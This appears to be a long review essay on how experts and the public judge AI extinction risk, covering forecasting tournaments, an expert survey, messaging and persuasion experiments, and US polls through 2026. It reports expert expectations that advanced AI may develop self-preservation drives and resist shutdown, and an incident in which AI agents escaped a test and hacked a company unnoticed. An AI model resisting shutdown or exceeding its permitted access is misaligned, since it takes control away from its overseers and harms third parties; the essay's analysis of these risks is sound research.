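The two camps' forecasts for the next thousand years were much more alike. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. I wouldn't read this as agreement about extinction, because the sceptics may have put most of their 30% on the milder outcomes. Still, "sceptic" seems a misleading name for someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster over that period.

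The two groups started their forecasts from different base rates. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so anything as drastic as extinction within decades needs very strong evidence. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

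These differences look more like a disagreement about how to reason than carelessness on either side. One approach may still be better than the other, but teaching people about anchoring, or giving them another month to talk, probably won't make them agree.

### Tools and agents

Experts may also disagree because they hold different worldviews. Field describes two, based on his survey of 111 AI experts. In the first, AI is a controllable tool, and in the second, it is, or will become, an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn AIs off. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

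The averages below are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Share of all experts who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

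Academics and people in industry were nearly as ready as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives in AI. They differed much more from safety researchers about whether people could switch AI off. Many of them therefore seem to accept that AI may come to resist shutdown but doubt that it could succeed. However, there were only about ten safety researchers in the comparison.

I'm not convinced that experts form two distinct camps. Field found that answers to some statements were correlated, but that would also happen if experts' views ranged continuously from relaxed to worried, with most somewhere in the middle. Also, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't require AGI.

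Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the arguments explains some of the scepticism. Only 21% of the experts he surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. (His abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but another 16% knew a little about it and some of the rest recognised the name.) Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The sceptics in Rosenberg's project are stronger evidence against this explanation. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the other side's case, but at the end they put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12%.

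### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates vary so widely because forecasters have nothing to base them on. They see three ways to justify a probability: counting similar cases, deriving it from a reliable theory, or asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement. AI extinction has no clearly similar cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgement, and they call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object in particular to governments using these estimates, because a state that restricts people's freedom, for instance by forbidding companies to release AI models openly, owes them a justification they can examine.

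A forecaster might answer that her track record is a reason to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with fair confidence using a logarithmic score, and a trillion using the Brier score.

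The task can be made easier than the example suggests. Most of those forecasts don't help distinguish the two forecasters, who differ only on events rarer than 1%. If researchers gave both of them the same questions, all about events that rare, roughly a thousand would be enough under the logarithmic score, which is difficult but not unrealistic. As with the tests on lightning deaths, the harder problem is that skill at judging such events may not carry over to AI.

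They also list reasons why estimates may be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and a high p(doom) can signal commitment among people who work on AI safety. Because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily, an unsure forecaster does better to choose the upper end of her range. They leave aside the reasons why estimates may be too low because, they argue, anyone who wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. That may be a sound rule for governments, but it doesn't establish whether the estimates are too high.

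If any of the tournament's figures must be used, one argument for preferring the superforecasters' is that earlier research had found that experts forecast less well. The results up to 2025 weaken that argument, because the two groups were equally accurate overall and the experts did better on AI.

One reply, from the forecaster Ezra Karger, is that policymakers will argue about these risks anyway, and published estimates give them a common starting point. Someone far more or less worried than the forecasters can then say what she thinks they missed. This seems right to me as a defence of publishing the forecasts together with the reasons for them, but it doesn't justify using 3% in a cost-benefit calculation.

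Another reply is that some decisions don't depend on which group is right. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters put the probability of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. They may have believed that AI was more neglected. When asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody were spending anything yet, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share and AI the second largest by the end of the tournament. But participants could only choose among existential risks, so their answers don't show that a government should move money from hospitals to reducing AI risk.

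One of the sceptics in Rosenberg's project said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying calls for the same response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this reasoning dangerous. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, enough to justify very costly measures on paper. When billions of lives are at stake, almost any probability above zero gives the same result, so the conclusion rests on a figure that nobody can check.

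Uncertainty about the risk also makes it hard to justify confident opposition to restrictions on AI development. Narayanan and Kapoor write that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk, and one of their readers asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but thought governments should also check whether those policies would be good enough if the risk is high.

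A second reader pointed out that it isn't clear how much effort to prevent the disaster experts assume when they give a p(doom). If astronomers were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of extinction by asteroid would be close to zero, but they would still need to keep watching. Similarly, an expert who says 1% may think AI is fairly safe, or may think it is very dangerous but expect governments and companies to work hard on the problem. A minister deciding whether to do that work needs two estimates of the risk, one with the work and one without it, but the tournament asked for only one.

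## What framing and new information do to people's judgements

The sceptics in Rosenberg's project barely changed their estimates after weeks of studying AI risk, but members of the public, most of whom have thought much less about it, can change theirs after reading a few headlines. A headline may give readers new information or only frame what they already know, and most experiments on AI risk combine the two. These experiments measure how much people's judgements change, but it is harder to find out whether the new judgements are better or whether they last.

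### Do warnings of extinction distract people from other harms?

Critics of the extinction warnings often argue that the warnings divert attention from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the "distraction hypothesis" in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people.

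The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines came from real stories, but the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

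Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The article concentrates on their ratings of whether AI is capable of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The capability question was muddled because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone might be sure that AI could cause extinction one day but also sure that it won't. The researchers noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

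People rated immediate risks higher than existential ones for both capability and likelihood, even when they had just read about existential threats. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, much as the German public rated AI destroying humanity as no worse than some ordinary abuses. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are more concerned about immediate harms. Strictly, the ratings show that people think those harms are more likely. Someone could think misinformation is much more likely than extinction and still worry more about extinction.

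The doom headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm. The table shows the estimated effects of reading them:

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect of doom headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
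| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up by one point and the rest not moving. A small p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large an effect. The researchers adjusted the p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. After the adjustment, the effect on existential capability is convincing on the five-point scale and doubtful on the ten-point one. The article's regressions for existential risks cover only capability, so they don't show whether the headlines made people think extinction was more likely or would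 be worse.

There was also no consistent sign that doom headlines distracted people from AI's immediate harms. If anything, the headlines in the first experiment made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, as you would expect if alarming news raises general worry about AI. In the second experiment, however, readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The third experiment deserves more weight because each participant rated every statement about immediate risks instead of just one. It found a small rise, and a calculation from its p-value indicates that a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

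However, people can pay less attention to a problem without thinking it any less serious. The participants rated each risk separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another. A minister may worry about both biased hiring software and extinction but have time to pass a law on only one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make existing harms less visible. According to the review, Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against individual readers being distracted, but it doesn't show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention.

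In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That limit is appropriate, because her participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. The experiments can't show how reading such headlines every day for a year affects someone, or what happens when a newspaper runs an extinction story instead of one about deepfakes.

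### Too deadly to think about, or too far away?

Warnings of extinction can easily raise people's judgements of AI risk, yet few people campaign about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the subject itself puts people off. To get the public to demand regulation that would also reduce catastrophic risks, they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead.

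One of their reasons is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of death make us defensive, so we ignore or reject the message and cling to what we already believed. A book title that says everyone will die would catch people's attention but lead them to dismiss the argument.

People also underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities double every four months, they will be eight times as great after one year and 512 times as great after three. Someone who expects each year to add as much as the first will predict that they will be only 22 times as great after three years, and may find an accurate forecast absurd.

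Their third reason is that people engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This is close to *psychological distance*. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an event as psychologically distant if it seems removed from oneself in time, space, social connection or likelihood. A burst pipe in your kitchen tonight is close in all four ways, and a drought that might affect strangers abroad in 2070 is distant in all four. People tend to think of distant events abstractly and of close ones in concrete detail.

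Extinction by AI is an awkward case for this theory. It would happen where people live and to everyone they love, so it can be distant only in time and likelihood. Hubinger's phrase "within the next decade" removes much of the distance in time, which leaves likelihood. But if "distant" partly means "unlikely", then saying that people think extinction is unlikely because it feels distant explains little.

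Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the roles of death avoidance and personal relevance from research on other subjects. Their evidence about AI shows which topics people respond to but doesn't test these explanations.

In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as an important problem. When asked about particular harms, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, which is close to the share concerned about jobs.

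They also found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 extinction statement, while stories about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots attracted much more search interest in August 2025. Searches show what people wanted to know more about, but they are weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is, because someone may believe an alarming headline without wanting to look it up.

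### What the message test measured

An October 2025 study tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last.

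That is good evidence that Americans in late 2025 found the messages about jobs more compelling than the ones about extinction. But the method measures only relative appeal. A respondent who found all 18 messages persuasive would still have had to pick the least compelling of every four, and if she always picked one about extinction, those messages would score badly despite having persuaded her. The test also relied on people to judge what would move them to act, and didn't check whether anyone signed a petition.

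Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One of the mental health messages described AI as a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt what was real, and it did badly enough to lower the whole theme's result. Without it, people would have chosen the theme's other messages as best about as often as worst. Better-written messages about extinction might have done better, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than style.

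The results also don't fit well with the idea that people avoid thinking about death. In focus groups, people who talked about children kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, although such weapons could kill the respondents too. The weapons result counts against terror management theory, but the focus-group discussions may not, because the theory is mainly about one's own death.

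Some people who reject the extinction statement seem to prioritize other vast problems that will do much of their harm in the future. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected it, many of those who thought other priorities mattered more mentioned climate change.

### Stark warnings and vivid stories

Other tests contradict the prediction that people will dismiss a message about everyone dying. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* describes an April 2023 study in which 350 Americans estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, before and after reading or watching one of seven news items. The average estimate rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 percentage points. The largest rise came after a *Time* article in which Yudkowsky bluntly said he expected advanced AI to kill everyone.

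With only 50 people per item, a few very high answers could explain some of these differences. Yudkowsky's article also wasn't the most effective on every measure. It raised average concern by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 1.5 for items from *The Economist* and CNN. Two items from Fox News raised concern least, and Fox News was also the outlet participants trusted least. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trust explains the difference, but the items also differed in content.

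The results are evidence against the idea that people dismiss a stark warning once they have read it. But participants were paid to read Yudkowsky's article to the end, so the results don't show whether people would choose to read it. Someone who dislikes thinking about death might never click on it at home.

Communicators can make a risk concrete without choosing an everyday harm. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about a risk such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. One version of each story followed a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem.

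Every story raised concern about AI, but the ones about a single victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others drew on news reports. So people can find a deadly future event compelling if they can picture what happens to one person.

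That complicates the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which treats "concrete" and "close to everyday life" as nearly the same. A story about one family during an AI takeover could be concrete without being close to everyday life, though it would still have to avoid seeming like a film plot. A reader of Ward's results also pointed out that concern is a poor goal unless people are also learning something true. A vivid story can raise people's estimates of a risk whether or not those estimates were too low to begin with.

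Ashkinaze and colleagues provide a better test of whether closeness changes minds, although they studied cyberattacks on satellites and cuts to science funding instead of AI risk. Some participants used an AI system to write a story about how one of these events would affect their lives, such as having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. Others read a story written by an expert, or used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

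| Effect of writing a personal story (standard deviations) | Science funding (1,007 people) | Satellite attacks (894 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with reading an expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

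Writing the story made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed people's views on science funding much less than their views on protecting satellites. Part of this difference may come from the questions, since the team asked two about policy in the first study and seven in the second. Still, campaigners who make extinction feel close can't assume that people will then support their policies. The team didn't ask whether people thought the events had become more likely.

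### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, for 35 minutes, and took questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an anonymous survey of attendees taken just before and just after the event. Kestin and Soares wrote the paper, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

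Survey respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming companies can develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both times, 29 moved to a higher range, 54 stayed where they were and six moved to a lower one. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

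| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed the same | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

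The natural explanation is that newcomers heard the arguments for the first time, while everyone else had already taken them into account. The four groups had similar estimates before the event, so the more familiar people did not have less room to rise. The fall among experts means little, because it comes from two people.

But the survey asked people only after the event how familiar they had been with the arguments. Someone who would have called himself moderately familiar beforehand might hear so much that surprised him that he decides he had known only a little. If he also raised his estimate, he would appear in the table as a newcomer whose mind the talk had changed. Such cases could produce some of the pattern even if prior knowledge made no difference.

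The audience had also chosen to come, and 57% of them already put the probability at 40% or more before the talk. The newcomers were probably more open to the argument than newcomers in general. Of the 129 people who answered the first survey, 40 have no matching answers from the second. If people who found Soares unconvincing were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the talk would appear more persuasive than it was.

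Without a control group, it's hard to know how much of the rise came from the arguments. Soares had just spent an hour defending a high estimate, and people who saw the same question again could easily guess which way the organisers expected them to move. Anonymity makes it less likely they changed their answers to please anyone, but doesn't rule it out. Kestin and Soares could have compared the audience with people who attended a different lecture and answered the same survey twice, though only random assignment would make the groups properly comparable.

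The paper reports that the results are 3,734 times more likely under its best-fitting hypothesis than if people who changed their answers were equally likely to move up or down. This is good evidence that the rise wasn't due to chance, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a good argument, a persuasive speaker or a wish to please, since all three would push answers up.

The ranges also make the size of the change uncertain. A change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points, because the recorded midpoint would rise from 50% to 70%, while a change from 41% to 59% would count as zero.

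People also became more confident in their answers, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 points among those who had known a little. Kestin and Soares take this as further evidence that people were updating their beliefs. It may be, but a skilled speaker can also make an audience more confident in a wrong answer.

Two other studies do suggest that new information affects people less when they know more. The personal stories about science funding made the issue feel closer than the expert's story did, by 0.55 standard deviations among people who knew little about it and 0.16 among people who knew more. Field found only slight shifts towards greater concern among AI experts after they read articles about AI safety, too small to establish that the articles had any effect. The experts liked an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best, but that doesn't show that it persuaded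 them.

### Three minutes of reading

Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a more dramatic result from a smaller study. In it, 100 Americans spent about three minutes on one of four short readings, then said how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Of these, 79% said they had become more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned".

Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern beforehand. The 79% is the share of participants who said the reading had changed them, not a measured change in answers like the one at Harvard. People may not remember how worried they were three minutes earlier, and after reading a warning they may say they are more concerned to be polite. Twenty of the participants were also Wilson's friends and family. No comparison group read something unrelated, so we can't tell how many people would have reported a change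 anyway.

Wilson's effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) measures how much the four readings differed from one another in their effect on concern, and those differences were small enough to be due to chance. It doesn't support Wilson's conclusion that the readings had a moderate effect on concern, because it would be the same if every reading had raised everyone's concern by an extra ten points. The study offers a weak hint that a story about gradually losing control worked better than an explanation of how AI systems pursue their goals, which would fit Ward's finding about vivid stories.

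People's estimates can also fall after they read an argument that AI is dangerous. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal surveys in which about 570 people estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments (one a control), and then estimated the probability again. In the first survey, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them.

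Counterarguments may be partly responsible. AI Impacts ran the surveys and posted the results, and one reader remarked that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the direction of the effect. The reader suggested following each one with a reply. At Harvard, Soares could reply to each of Kestin's objections, so the event was a weaker test of both sides than it may sound. A debate against someone like Etzioni might have had a different result.

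The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people making catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about dangerous new AI agents did less well. The argument that experts are worried did worst, which AI Impacts found interesting because people often use it in public. However, participants found none of the arguments very compelling, rating each one, including the control, between 2 and 3 out of 5.

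These studies, along with the earlier finding that articles warning of catastrophe changed views substantially, show that a short text can raise how risky people judge AI to be, though the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what else they read with it. Hoes and Gilardi provide the strongest evidence because they randomly assigned people to groups and included a control group, and their effect is among the smallest. Studies without a control group can't separate the effect of the information from other reasons people change their answers, which is a good reason to distrust the largest reported effects.

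### Whether the change lasts

None of Hoes and Gilardi, Kestin and Soares, Wilson or the Existential Risk Observatory followed up with participants weeks later. This is normal in research on persuasion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of studies that used AI to try to change people's minds, found that nearly all measured opinions only immediately afterwards. The best evidence about how long changes in opinion last therefore comes from studies of other topics.

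*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which used evidence to respond to each person's reasons for believing it. Encouragingly, belief fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed people for longer and found more decay. In September 2026, the researchers again measured the attitudes of 2,782 people who had talked with either an AI system or a skilled human persuader, typically ten months earlier. The effect of talking to the AI had shrunk substantially but was still detectable, while the effect of talking to a human was not. In another of their experiments, AI and professional canvassers had both persuaded people to give to charity, but about four and a half months later neither had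 a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

It may be harder to change people's minds permanently about extinction from AI than about a conspiracy theory. A person who learns why a supposed piece of evidence for a conspiracy is wrong can remember that fact and use it again. Someone who leaves a talk thinking that AI has a 70% chance of ending humanity has no comparable fact to remember, and the next day she will see everyone else carrying on as usual. But new incidents may remind her of the argument and make it seem stronger. Researchers could test whether the change lasts by randomly assigning people to read about extinction or about another aspect of AI, then asking for their estimates again six months later, preferably in a survey that doesn't remind them of the first.

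## American opinion from the 2023 extinction statement to the incidents of 2026

The summer of 2026 resembled a longer, messier version of these experiments. Within three months, Americans learned that AI agents had broken out of a test, that researchers inside the industry feared for the human race, and that the heads of leading AI companies wanted to slow down. But there was no control group of Americans who missed the news. The nearest substitute is a question asked both before and after the summer, and pollsters asked few such questions.

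### Broad agreement, little worry

In 2023, Rethink Priorities put the Center for AI Safety's statement to Americans, and 59% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Few of those who agreed are likely to have worried much about it day to day. In April of that year, some weeks before the statement appeared, Rethink Priorities (2023) had asked 2,444 US adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% of the population worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot.

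Most people also thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction. Only 9% called it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50 years. These answers are compatible with the 59%, because people can want governments to deal with a risk they consider small and rarely think about.

Some respondents may have kept quiet about their fears to avoid looking unhinged. To check, Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what percentage of Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13%, slightly above the 9% who said so themselves. The difference could reflect slight under-reporting, since people who are embarrassed by a fear may still attribute it to others, or it could mean that people overestimate how alarmed others are.

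Other pollsters got more dramatic figures by asking about "concern". Also in April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. Yet only 28% in the Rethink Priorities poll worried even a fair amount about bad effects of any kind from AI. Rethink Priorities points out that "concerned" might mean thinking the outcome is probable, thinking it would be terrible, or feeling anxious about it. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is nearly impossible can truthfully say they are very concerned about it. Most of the headline figures from 2026 have the same ambiguity.

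### From July to September 2026

In 2023 the case for worrying about loss of control rested mainly on arguments about future systems. By September 2026 people could point to an actual break-in by OpenAI's agents, which had hacked Hugging Face during testing. Neither company knew at first, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026).

Warnings from insiders followed. Coxon resigned on 8 September, and Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% the next day. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each endorsed it, according to the SmarterArticles blog essay *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). President Trump, by contrast, when a reporter asked him on 11 September whether he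 had concerns about extinction, said, "No, I don't have any," and that he was worried about failing to win the race in AI. Later in the month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models.

These events gave people something definite to picture, but made some parts of the danger more concrete than others. The hack showed that AI agents could escape a test and attack strangers. It killed nobody, however, and any explanation of how hacking a company could lead to human extinction was still as hypothetical in September as it had been in June.

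### What people told the pollsters

Public First, a London polling company, began a survey for the news outlet Politico the day after Amodei's essay appeared. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the results. Reuters and its polling partner Ipsos followed with a poll within the week. Quinnipiac University released its poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research published another in October, which the Associated Press described in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

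| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, 13–15 September, 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 17–20 September, 1,277 adults | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | Negative 39%, positive 11% |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
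| AP-NORC, October | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

(The questions are paraphrases.)

Politico's headline figure was that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk. That figure is hard to interpret because one person may call a 2% probability "moderate" and another may use the word for 40%. "Almost certain" is clearer, and the 17% who chose it were surprisingly pessimistic, far more so than Hubinger, whose "more than 10%" had caused much of the alarm. Some of the 17% may have been expressing strong disapproval of AI, since an online survey offers few other ways to do so.

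Quinnipiac's 73% is the largest figure, and it comes from the mildest wording. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially" threaten human survival, while YouGov's 2023 question, which produced 46%, was about AI causing the end of the human race. That is a much stronger claim, and a person could easily be concerned about the first possibility and not the second. The two figures therefore don't show that fear of extinction rose by more than half.

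People also worried more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Similarly, in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that humans would use the models to do it. Quinnipiac's 33% presumably understates the share who fear autonomous AI, because many of those who chose human misuse are likely to fear both.

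Without an earlier answer to the same question, it is unclear whether the 33% who chose autonomous agents is a high or low share. It may seem low because the summer's most famous incident involved agents acting without permission, but it could be high if only 15% would have chosen autonomous agents in June.

In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the country's workers, so the high rating for control doesn't show that people thought losing control was especially likely.

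#### A survey that only looks like a reaction

In October, Chapman University published its yearly survey of what Americans fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that fears about AI were in the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy came seventh. Radio listeners who had seen the September headlines would naturally connect them with these results.

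But Chapman's data are from spring, before the hack. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek news report, says that interviews with 1,221 adults took place between 7 and 21 April. It gives the shares who were afraid or very afraid as 51.9% for politics and 49.7% for the economy. It also explains that the questions were new, so these fears could not have appeared in the previous year's top ten.

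An older question, about AI replacing people in the workforce, allows a comparison. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) found that 46.8% were afraid of this, and its *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) found 49.2%. Marketplace places the equivalent fear somewhere in the top 25 for 2026, below the economy, which ranked seventh. If the wording stayed the same, at most 49.7% were afraid of it in 2026, so this fear rose by no more than half a point in the year that AI entered the top ten.

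### How far opinion moved

Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare because most surveys cover only one point in time. A few pollsters, however, have repeated their questions. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly question about the harm and good AI does. Quinnipiac University asks a similar question about people's day-to-day lives, and last did so in March, when it interviewed 1,397 adults for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

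| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 50%, June 2025 | 52%, June 2026 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 31%, 2025 | 39%, 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| The same question (Quinnipiac University) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
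| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |

The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the question was first asked in March, and the headline described it as a new high in anxiety. But each poll has a margin of error of three points, so the margin on the difference between two polls is about four, and the three-point rise since August could easily be due to chance. Because the August poll was taken after the July hack, the rise can at most reflect the September warnings.

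Only Quinnipiac's question spans the whole summer, and the answers hardly changed. The share expecting more harm than good fell by two points, within the margin of error, and the share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. This is decent evidence that the incidents did not sour people's general view of AI much further, but weak evidence about how they judge the risk of extinction. Someone might think AI far more dangerous to humanity than they did in March and still expect it to help them with everyday tasks such as email.

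The larger change had come earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026, when the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell by seven points, from 18% to 11%, and the optimistic share fell by only four. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people making up their minds about a technology they had previously ignored.

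#### The one question about the end of the human race

When YouGov repeated its question about AI ending the human race, concern fell from 46% in April 2023 to about 43% that November, in a poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023). By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing site. The drop from 43% to 36% is too large to put down to chance. In Gallup's polls, the share who thought AI did more harm than good also fell, from 40% in 2023 to 31%, before returning to 39%.

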